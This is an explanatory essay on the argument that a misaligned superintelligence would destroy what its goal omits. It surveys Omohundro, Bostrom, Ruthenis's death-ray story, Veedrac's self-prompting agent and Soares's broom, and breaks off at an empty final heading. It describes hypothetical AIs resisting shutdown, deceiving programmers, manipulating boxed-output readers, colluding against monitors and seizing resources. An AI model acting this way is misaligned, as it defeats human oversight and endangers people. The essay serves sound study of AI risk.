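# The Poorly-Aimed Death Ray: Why a Powerful Optimiser Might Destroy What It Does Not Value

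## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The poorly aimed death ray is an image for the argument that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people would destroy whatever its goal leaves out, without malice, as a side effect of pursuing that goal. The image comes from a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, which compares superintelligence to a planet-destroying beam that its makers must aim perfectly the first time they fire it. The argument is older than the image. Researchers have put forward versions of it since the 2000s, and it is still a large part of the case for expecting advanced AI to cause human extinction. The research leadership at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long associated with that case, puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments step in soon.

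Any goal that people write into a machine, or train into it, depends on only some features of the world. A weak machine with such a goal does little harm because it can change little. But almost everything within a powerful machine's reach, including sunlight, metal and farmland, would serve the goal better if rearranged, so the machine rearranges it. This works out well for whatever the goal measures, but nothing in the goal protects the rest. People need many things that a goal could easily omit, such as breathable air and a tolerable temperature, so the omission alone could kill everyone. Nate Soares of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

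A machine with a bad goal will destroy the things its goal omits only if three other conditions hold. It must be able to change those things, changing them must help the goal at least a little, and nothing else must restrain it, such as a penalty in the goal or a rival strong enough to stop it. Omission alone is not enough. For example, a chess program's goal omits people, but chess programs have not killed anyone. Most disagreement about the argument concerns one of these conditions.

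### The terms

Suppose the owner of a garden goes abroad for the summer and leaves a gardener one instruction: grow as much grass as you can.

The gardener is an *optimiser*, a process that moves the world towards states that rank high on some goal. A thermostat is also one, in a small way. The word suits the argument because it implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "superintelligence" for the machine he hoped to see built.

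*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly an optimiser concentrates outcomes on the states its goal ranks highest. A gardener who wants as much grass as possible, but gives the lawn only an hour a week, applies little of it. Many possible gardens have slightly more grass than last year's, and most of them still have a pond. If the gardener instead works every daylight hour with a hired digger, the pressure is much greater and the result is more or less always the same garden, with turf from wall to wall, the pond filled in, the flower beds gone and the apple tree felled because it cast shade.

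The owner cared about grass mainly as a stand-in for a pleasant garden. A *proxy* is a goal that an AI pursues in place of what people really value, and an *unmentioned feature* is anything people value that the proxy does not measure, like the pond. An AI is *misaligned* when its goal differs from what its designers intended. It may still understand what they intended, just as the gardener may know that the owner loved the pond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point about machines in *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on the book. An AI with the goal of making people smile could understand that its designers wanted people to be happy and still manipulate their facial muscles, because its goal is only to produce smiles.

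The death of the frogs along with the pond was a *side effect*, a change to the world that counts neither for nor against the goal. The gardener treated the frogs with *indifference*, which here means giving something no weight at all, positive or negative. An indifferent gardener would destroy every frog in the garden for one more blade of grass, whereas someone who cared about frogs even slightly would give up a little grass to keep them.

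A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people across almost all tasks. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, set a similar standard: systems that outperform human experts in virtually all intellectual work. A chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in engineering, persuasion, finance and research too, and could apply its optimisation pressure to a whole planet.

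An optimiser that is indifferent to us would leave the world in a different state from one that is hostile. Marklund and colleagues compare indifference to people cutting down a rainforest. The loggers mean the animals no harm, and the outcome, though catastrophic for the animals, is arguably much better than if people had set out to torture them. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of chimpanzees. Hardly anyone hates chimpanzees and many people work to protect them, but they are endangered because people want the land they live on and its timber.

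The distinction answers one common objection. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complains that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and asks why clever robots would want to depose their masters. His complaint is fair against stories of robot rebellion, but it does not apply to an argument in which the machine has no wish to dominate anybody.

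### Three ways an AI could kill people

Writers on the subject describe several routes from a misaligned superintelligence to human deaths, and often run them together.

People might die from the side effects of the AI's activity. Factories, power plants and launch sites on a vast scale would heat and pollute the planet. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disputes much else in the argument, considers this a serious possibility. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he calls the by-products of rapid industrialisation, and the damage they would do to the climate, more plausible and more important than the exotic engineering Soares describes.

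People might also die because of the energy the AI collects. Soares gives the example of an AI that surrounds the sun with energy collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Living things are also a source of fuel. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy that a day's sunlight delivers to the same area, though he warns that he has not checked the figure in years. He also addresses the objection that space holds far more energy than the Earth does. He answers that the AI has reason to harvest the Earth as well, as long as this yields more energy than it uses.

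The AI might also kill people on purpose, because they are a threat. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI to remove people than to protect everything it builds from whatever they build next.

The death ray argument concerns deaths caused by the by-products of an AI's activity or by its use of resources. No step of the AI's plan in those cases is meant to kill anyone, so the deaths are side effects in the sense defined above. An AI that kills people because they are a threat does take account of them, if only as an obstacle. The two kinds of killing also depend differently on how powerful the AI is. Christiano finds killing to win a conflict most plausible for weak AI systems, since a very strong one could guard against people with a trivial share of its resources. But a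 stronger AI can also put more of the Earth to use.

### Where the idea came from

People have long feared getting exactly what they asked for. *Superintelligence 12* mentions King Midas and the genies of folklore, and traces this fear about AI to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. The modern argument adds a reason to expect trouble from nearly any goal, even a harmless one.

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), gave that reason its first full statement and appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present in an advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk the following month, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot has reason to make its preferences consistent,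 because inconsistent ones waste resources. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and gain nothing. In the limit, Omohundro argued, a self-improving system comes to act as if it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes. If the score counts games of chess, the robot will resist being switched off, because it would then play no more games. It will also acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because they help with almost any goal, and the score doesn't count the harm to whoever had them before. Omohundro concluded that, without careful design, the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

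In a chapter on AI for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how far the destruction could reach. He imagined an AI that solves the problem of how proteins fold, has proteins made to order, and uses them to develop molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. He guessed that this might take about a week, and stressed that the scenario was only something he had thought of. An AI with such machinery could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its target, and people would survive only if it chose the new arrangement with some regard for them. In a remark that became the argument's motto, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, and "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He concluded that engineers should assume the AI will have unlimited power, because a design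 that would hurt people under that assumption is already wrong.

Later versions of the argument rely less on science fiction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice", which argues from scarcity that people need resources to live and AIs may have other uses for those resources. By 2016 Yudkowsky was putting the argument in economic terms. His list of premises, which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted and answered, describes leaving a person alive as an "opportunity cost" to an AI that makes paperclips, because the AI could have made paperclips from that person.

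Bostrom separated the premises and defended each one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two theses that he carried over into the book two years later. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't count on an intelligent machine to become wise or kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Bostrom disliked calling these means "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge, and he observed that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

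He was also more guarded than Omohundro. An agent that expects nobody to exploit the incoherence in its beliefs may lose little by keeping it, and an agent without cheap technology, or with rivals as strong as itself, may gain little by taking more resources. The full argument therefore also needs the premise that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. A university seminar's outline of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists this premise beside the two theses. The book also names two ways of failing. In *perverse instantiation*, as in the smile example, the AI satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its designers would hate. In *infrastructure profusion*, the AI turns most of the world into equipment for pursuing a goal that looked modest, such as settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

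### The positions and the questions between them

The argument's strongest proponents hold that any error in aiming a superintelligence is fatal. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) maintains that most states of the world such a machine might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. Many of these proponents add that a narrow goal, one that depends on only a few features of the world, gives no protection. Some researchers disagree, holding that designers can limit an AI's effects, for instance by penalising it for every change it makes to the rest of the world. Others, including Christiano, hold that even a misaligned superintelligence might spare people because it would give up so little by doing so. Still others hold that the argument describes the wrong kind of machine. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) contends that a chess program's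 goal has no meaning outside the search space its designers defined.

These positions differ on three questions. Does an optimiser push the features its goal leaves out to their worst values, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known remark about unconstrained variables suggests? How small an error in the goal could cause a catastrophe? What do today's AI systems do to things nobody told them to protect?

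## The case that any error of aim is fatal: the death ray story

In *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* (June 2022), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis tells the story of an engineer whose employer has a volcano lair and wants to blow up Jupiter. The engineer's team has found strange crystals that fire a narrow, destructive beam when poked. The beam's power grows "superexponentially" with the force of the poke, so a rifle shot should be enough to destroy Jupiter.

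Aiming is the hard part because the beam's direction depends, in a seemingly random way, on where the poke lands and how hard it is. Firing from space would be safer, but the employer insists on a cavern under the volcano with a long tunnel to the surface. If the beam even grazes the tunnel, the Earth explodes. If the engineer says the job is impossible, the employer will hire a less pessimistic one.

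### The attempted fixes

Ruthenis doesn't tie the engineer's attempts to particular proposals for AI safety, so any pairing is an interpretation. Most of them do have a sober counterpart in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster that appeared on the same forum. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind.)

The engineer sensibly starts by testing the crystals at settings too weak to destroy the Earth, and learns to predict the beam's direction at the next setting with 97 per cent confidence. At full power, the small remaining error sends the beam into the tunnel wall. This resembles training an AI while it is too weak to do harm and trusting its good behaviour to last. Yudkowsky objects that nobody can train an AI on the dangerous case itself, because a run in which it kills its operators leaves no one to correct it.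 Whatever it learns in safe conditions has to carry over to very different ones, where new problems may appear. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers, which a weak system may never do. Ruthenis later defended the same doubt in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, arguing that the encouraging studies some researchers cite examine different systems from those the theory describes.

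Firing the death ray weakly is safe, because if the beam hits Jupiter, Jupiter survives and the employer tells the engineer to try again. Yudkowsky calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop a rival laboratory from building something deadly six months later. He thinks somebody will have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", one large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and that no weak system could manage it. This argument concerns competition and has little to do with aim. Firing weakly would work if every laboratory agreed to stay at a harmless setting and kept to the agreement. Yudkowsky expects such an agreement only to buy time, unless computer hardware and software also stop improving worldwide.

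The engineer then turns to defences against a beam that has already gone astray. The first is shielding around the cavern and tunnel, but the beam goes straight through it. This suggests *boxing*, running an AI on an isolated system and controlling what gets out. Yudkowsky thinks boxing can work only on fairly weak AIs, because somebody has to read the output and a clever enough AI could manipulate the reader. The next defence is an off switch, but the beam kills the engineer before any signal of the misfire reaches their brain. The last is a fast targeting system that turns the crystal the moment the beam strays, but in that fraction of a second the beam releases enough energy to destroy the Earth. This system seems similar to automatic monitoring, or to retraining an AI as its mistakes are found.

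In the story, the off switch is merely too slow, whereas the usual worry about an AI is that it would resist being switched off, like Omohundro's chess robot. Yudkowsky reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent design for an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to bring it about, but never found one. A crystal can't resist, so the story understates this problem. It also overstates how quickly a targeting error would do damage, because a beam does all its damage at once, whereas an AI would need time to acquire things and build with them, and nobody knows how much.

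A narrower beam, which probably stands for an AI with a narrow goal, still hits the wall. The engineer also fires several beams together, hoping their errors will cancel out, but they don't cancel perfectly and one beam hits the floor. This looks like a plan to have AIs check one another, and Ruthenis hints at this by linking to John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) at the top of the story. Wentworth compares such plans to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He thinks they are brittle because something unforeseen will go wrong and leave one or two monsters loose in the city.

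Several of Wentworth's readers replied that engineers often build reliable things out of unreliable parts. Computer memory corrects its own flipped bits, and data centres keep three copies of a file. Wentworth answered that error-correcting codes rest on a thorough theory of information, and that AI has no comparable theory. Another reader pointed out that redundancy works when failures are mostly independent, which seems the right test. Two AIs with similar training might well share a blind spot, and Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent ones to collude. But beams whose errors partly cancel are still better than one beam, and they fail in the story only because Ruthenis stipulates that partial success is worthless.

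Next the engineer exorcises the daemons from the crystal, and nothing changes. Reading the daemons as an AI's wants has the most support in the text of any of these pairings, because Ruthenis opens by attacking the hope that an AI would be safe if designers could remove its wants. Then the engineer modifies the crystal so that the beam harmlessly fades out soon after firing. The beam can't reach Jupiter, and the employer fires the engineer into the Sun. The counterpart would be a built-in limit on how far an AI's effects can spread, and in the story Ruthenis simply assumes that any limit strict enough to make the AI safe would also keep it from doing its job.

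The engineer's replacement decides that even better shielding should be enough, and destroys the Earth. This last attempt is more about laboratories than about machines, because an employer who gets rid of everyone who sees a problem will eventually be left with someone who fails to see it.

The Earth survives two of these attempts, the weak shot and the beam that fades, but the employer rejects both because Jupiter is still there. Most of the others would lower the risk in ordinary engineering, but they don't help here because grazing the Earth is as bad as hitting it directly.

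### What Ruthenis concludes, and what readers replied

"Accidentally killing us all is a natural property of superintelligence," Ruthenis writes. On this view, designers achieve very little by avoiding an AI that wants people dead, because they need one that will "deliberately spend a lot of effort on ensuring it's not killing us". Any sufficiently powerful AI has at its core an ability to rewrite some part of the world to a specification, and that ability kills people unless it is aimed exactly where they want it from the start.

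Ruthenis says of the death ray analogy, "By no means does anything here prove that it's a valid one." A reader could object that a little misalignment won't destroy the world, that AI can be useful without being dangerous in this way, or that intelligence isn't so powerful. Ruthenis wrote for people who had already dismissed those objections but had trouble seeing what was wrong with a given containment plan. The story may help them, but it gives doubters no reason to change their minds.

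The main disagreement in the comments on *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* was about volition. Jeff Rose argued that an AI without volition would be "incomparably safer" and very unlikely to cause extinction, since people could go slowly, build in stopping points and look at modelled results first. Rose thought it would still be dangerous, but only in the way that many powerful technologies are. Readers voted this comment down to minus eight. Victor Novikov answered that an AI has volition in the relevant sense as soon as somebody gives it a command, because it is then optimising something that affects the world. Richard Kennaway pointed out that in every year from 1990 to 2019, suicide accounted for less than 2 per cent of deaths worldwide and homicide for less than 1 per cent, and reckoned that at least 97 per cent of deaths therefore happen without anybody willing them.

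Kennaway's figures show that things without a will can kill, which Rose had already granted, but not that they could kill everyone, and heart disease has never come close to doing that. Novikov's reply is better because it gives a reason why a machine without wishes might be as dangerous as one with them, which is that it still selects actions by their results.

### Strong plans from a system that wants nothing

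Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), another LessWrong post, develops Novikov's point at length. Ruthenis recommends it as an alternative way to frame the danger. The post describes a language model that seems safe in every respect people usually worry about. The model predicts text, has no goals, keeps no memory between uses, and can do the equivalent of only about ten seconds of human thought at a time.

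The model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

Training made the model good at answering questions, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer. The model has no plan to become an agent, but the program is itself a crude agent, with a goal and a routine for pursuing it. The owner reads the code and declines to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed, or sent off a dozen orders for paperclips. In the worst version, one copy of the model writes code to coordinate the effort better, later copies improve that code, and the result is a self-improving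 system that spreads through the owner's computers with no goal except paperclips.

Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because its plan then calls some other model instead. Asking only for advice on running a paperclip factory doesn't help either if the best advice is to invent self-replicating machines that could also wipe everyone out. The tiger in Veedrac's title is the quality of the plans, and an agent is just an effective tool for carrying them out.

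This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system without wants can't produce a dangerous plan, but it is a weaker answer to Rose. The owner who doesn't run the program comes to no harm, and Veedrac concedes that declining would have been much harder if an intelligent agent had been working to change the owner's mind. Rose's safeguard works as long as people read the code first. Veedrac also covers the growth from a ten-second text predictor to a paperclip civilisation in only a few paragraphs, with no evidence for any of the steps. One critical commenter on *Optimality is the tiger* complains that the post starts from an intuition, builds elaborate explanations of it and then phrases them as an argument.

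### The argument as a list of premises

A story is difficult to argue with because it has no premises to deny. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar complaint about the wider case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They write that their critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but "there is no standard argument to respond to".

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, had already written down a candidate, without endorsing it. They start from Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Their extreme form of it, *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction. The argument for it has four premises:

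1. Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that are hard to ground in physics.
2. A badly specified goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption would cause human extinction, because people need their bodies and their environment to survive. (They would probably also object, which might give the AI a reason to remove them first.)
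4. Restrictions on what the AI may do will by default fail if it is powerful enough, because the real world offers so many ways round them.

In the death ray story, the bad aim corresponds to the first premise, the exploding Earth to the third and the useless shielding to the fourth. Nothing corresponds to the second. The beam hits the wall by accident, so a lucky shot would have worked. An AI that fits the second premise takes things apart because doing so helps it achieve its goal, like the gardener who filled in the pond because grass would grow there. Luck wouldn't prevent this, which makes the argument more worrying than the story. Critics can dispute this premise specifically by questioning whether the AI would really gain enough from taking apart the things people need.

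Kovarik and colleagues call their hypothesis the weak version of the law because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. It implies that for nearly every goal, some degree of optimisation pressure would be fatal, but that degree might be far beyond any machine anyone could build. A sceptic about AI risk can accept that much. Ruthenis needs the stronger claim that a single level of pressure, within reach of the first superintelligence, is fatal for nearly every goal people might give it. The four premises don't determine where that level lies.

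Kovarik and colleagues ask what kind of formal model could test the premises, and they illustrate the problem with a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They can judge Bob's argument without a realistic model of spaceflight, but any model without a moving Moon would be irrelevant to it.

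A model of the extinction argument must meet similar conditions. It can't have an action labelled "harm", since the first premise is about how hard such things are to define. The optimiser must be able to dismantle nearly everything in the model, which rules out computer games with inert scenery. The model must also include outcomes that represent human extinction and some of the ways to get round a restriction that exist in the real world. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out a near-optimal strategy for each goal they want to study. They can do that for toy problems and some variants of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions.

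Every condition makes the model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to solve. The alternative is to experiment, which might mean building more and more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction caused by AI may be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

Barnett and colleagues object that nothing could refute the case for doom. If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a proof is weak evidence that people are safe and no evidence that they are in danger. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into parts and studying each with a simpler model.

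### What the story takes for granted

Ruthenis later stated the story's assumptions openly in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023): people get one chance, they have to get the AI's values "precisely right", and success with weak systems is unlikely to last as those systems become superintelligent.

A beam leaks when some of its energy goes sideways. An optimiser puts all its effort into raising its score, so the nearest equivalent to leakage is a gap between the score and what people want. That gap can lead the optimiser to change things people would rather it left alone.

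A tiny difference in aim can greatly change the result when optimisation is strong. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant takes random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the pick is about equally likely to come from either end, and replacing 0.499 with 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a vast number of them, the pick is almost certainly close to 1 when using 0.499 and close to 0 when using 0.501.

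Any number above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than zero is, and each number has a 0.2 per cent chance of being that high. If none is, the pick is equally likely to come from either half. So with *n* numbers, the chance that it comes from the bottom half is 0.998ⁿ ÷ 2. For ten numbers that is 49 per cent, so an engineer who tried both targets would have thought them interchangeable. The chance falls to about 7 per cent for a thousand numbers and roughly one in a billion for ten thousand.

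But the example depends on a near tie between opposite ends, so a small change in the target can switch the answer from one end to the other. Suppose the task is instead to pick the number *nearest* to 0.499. A wider search then brings the answer ever closer to 0.499, and wrongly aiming for 0.501 moves it by only 0.002. With this kind of goal, a small error in the target causes only a small error in the result, however strong the optimisation. Ruthenis assumes that human survival resembles the first task, but the story contains no argument for that.

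Ruthenis counts Yudkowsky among those who think the aim must be exact. Yet in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky scorns anyone who thinks he is asking for perfection. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He thinks present methods won't achieve even that. In effect, he thinks the aim is far off, whereas Ruthenis holds that an aim only slightly off is just as deadly. If Yudkowsky is right and Ruthenis is wrong, better aim is worth having even when it isn't perfect.

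The story also assumes that error doesn't shrink as power grows, since more force sends the beam in a new and unpredictable direction. Ruthenis expects AI to behave like this because Ruthenis believes that general intelligence is all or nothing. On this view, a system that acquires it will start to work in new ways, so earlier tests will no longer apply. If general ability comes by degrees instead, tests on each model are a fair guide to the next, and the engineer's 97 per cent could become 99 and then better. Even Ruthenis allows for a stage at which an AI has general intelligence but too little of it to kill everyone. Researchers could learn a lot from such a system, though Ruthenis doubts that they would recognise it.

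Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one shot, because people normally solve hard problems by failing at them many times. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses examples from engineering to defend the assumption that there is only one shot at artificial superintelligence (ASI). NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. No technician could reach it, but engineers could still send it software by radio, and in 1982 they sent an update to help the battery. The update overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

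The same post quotes several critics of the assumption. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures", and the AI researcher Sam Marks thinks talk of a first critical try plays down what people can learn from non-critical tries. The computer scientist Boaz Barak complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spaceships but never the reactors and spaceships that worked. Their book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak doesn't think experience with AI so far suggests a single fatal rung.

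A reply to Barak's post accepts that there could be warnings. An AI with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects more powerful AIs later, and people could learn from its failure. But an AI with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a situation that no earlier AI had faced, and its good behaviour would have to hold there the first time. Some step into untried conditions seems unavoidable, but its size is partly up to the builders. A laboratory that raises the power a little between tests takes a much smaller step than the engineer did, unless general intelligence arrives all at once.

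## The case that a narrow goal gives no protection

Designers who doubt that they can aim a superintelligence exactly might give it a narrow goal, hoping it will leave the rest of the world alone. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value, but "fill this cauldron" is easy to write down. The engineer in Ruthenis's story tries something similar by narrowing the beam, but it still hits the tunnel wall.

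A goal defines success without limiting what the agent may change to achieve it. Whether a cauldron is full on Tuesday depends on the pipes, the roof, the weather and whoever is in the room. The pipes depend on a reservoir and a pumping station, the pumping station depends on the power supply, and so on. An agent that controls only one bucket can ignore nearly all of this. An agent that could change any of it would find many changes that make a full cauldron slightly more likely, and a goal about the cauldron has no term for how those changes affect anyone else. A chess program is safe because it can only choose moves, not because its goal is narrow.

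### A cauldron that is almost certainly full

Soares explained the mechanism in a talk at Google, using the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom keeps fetching water long after the cauldron is full. Soares treats the broom as a program with two parts. One is a score, which is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The other is a search, which looks through the available actions, predicts the score each would lead to, and picks one with a high predicted score. The search only has to find a good action in the time it has, not the best one.

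The goal looks modest because the broom gets no points for extra buckets or a second cauldron, and no outcome scores more than 1. If the broom could be completely certain that the cauldron was full, it would have no reason to do anything else. But an agent that reasons sensibly from evidence is never completely certain. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The search therefore ranks actions by their *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full.

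Suppose that probability is 0.999. Another bucket, or a guard on the door, might raise it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. Mickey wouldn't flood his workshop for that, because he also cares about the floor. The broom's score has no term for the floor, so the search compares 0.9999 with 0.999 and picks the action with the larger number. Reaching 0.99999 would add another 0.00009. Each step adds a tenth as much as the one before and probably takes more water and metal, but using them up lowers the score only if the cauldron might need them later. Soares concludes that the goal is open-ended even though the score has a ceiling.

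The same arithmetic gives a capable broom a reason to resist when Mickey tries to stop it. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch the broom off while the cauldron is still empty, preventing this is worth about 0.01, or eleven times the gain from raising the probability of a full cauldron from 0.999 to 0.9999. Soares doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, but he thinks designers have to do extra work to avoid it. He also warns that a system with a modest overall goal may contain parts that maximise something else without limit, such as memory efficiency, in which case a safe overall goal might not help.

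The broom has a reason for restraint that the film leaves out, which is that drastic actions can endanger the cauldron too. If the broom seizes the city's reservoir, the city may send people with axes. Once the probability that the cauldron is full reaches 0.999, the broom has at most 0.001 left to gain, so it would reject any plan with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the cauldron empty. By contrast, an agent that scores a point for every paperclip might gamble on conquering the world, because a small chance of a vast number of paperclips can outweigh the few it already has. A goal with a ceiling should therefore make a moderately powerful agent cautious. But a superintelligence might well be able to take the reservoir with almost no risk of failure, and then the ceiling wouldn't hold it back.

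### Two strawberries on a plate

Filling a cauldron doesn't require a superintelligence, so a critic could say that the example proves little about the machines people would actually build. To address this objection, Yudkowsky uses a different task, in which an AI must place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else.

Yudkowsky uses the task of copying a strawberry cell by cell to isolate one problem, which is how to get a very capable AI to do any chosen task without causing a disaster. No laboratory can make such a copy. An AI that managed it would need biotechnology far beyond what people have now, and could presumably do great harm with it. But the goal avoids every hard question about what makes a life good, since a biologist can compare two strawberries without answering any of them. If designers can't get an AI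 to copy a strawberry safely, agreeing on human values won't be enough to prevent a disaster.

The task is also a harmless stand-in for a pivotal act. MIRI's researchers have favoured the least capable system that could carry out such an act while doing as little else as possible. They reason that adding abilities or complicating the goal makes an accident more likely.

Most of the difficulty is in "do nothing else". An AI that scores outcomes only by the strawberries is in the same position as the broom. It could always inspect the cells again, guard the plate, or grow a spare pair in case the first two differ somewhere. Yudkowsky's task doesn't show how hard it would be to build an AI that stops, since nobody has tried it with a system that could make the strawberries.

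One reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* thought the obvious solution was to tell the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or preventing it from going on as usual. The reader argued that if the AI can't understand "without disturbing", there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips" either.

The AI probably would understand, but as in Bostrom's smile example, it would still pursue only what raises its score. "As usual" is much harder to turn into a score than a count of paperclips, because making even one paperclip disturbs the world a little. The instruction is also no longer narrow, since it now covers everything people would call a disturbance, much as an impact penalty would. Any protection comes from this added clause.

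### The Riemann hypothesis

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. LessWrong's reference entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" began with him. In that version, as in Bostrom's, the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter rearranged into computing hardware, and humanity dies in the process.

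A request to settle the Riemann hypothesis seems innocent, because it concerns one mathematical statement and doesn't mention the solar system. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians can predict how common they should be on average. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the actual distribution never strays too far from this prediction.

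Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a real attempt that summer to have an AI settle the hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas numerically and checked one another's work. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of certain points lie where all of them would lie if the hypothesis were true, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

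Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. But on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had found one, which also covers a wider family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the timeline in his letter, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

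He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all four of his checks the next day, including one by a second, independently written checking program. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checking programs accepted.

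Nobody outside the company seems to know how much computing the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on a personal blog, complains that Alpöge doesn't say. The blogger had recently spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions and extra usage for a smaller piece of mathematics, and guesses that the Riemann proof needed at least a thousand times as much computation, which would cost more than a million dollars at the same prices. Even if that guess is a thousand times too low, one company supplied the computing without turning any planets into computers.

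### What the proof means for the thought experiment

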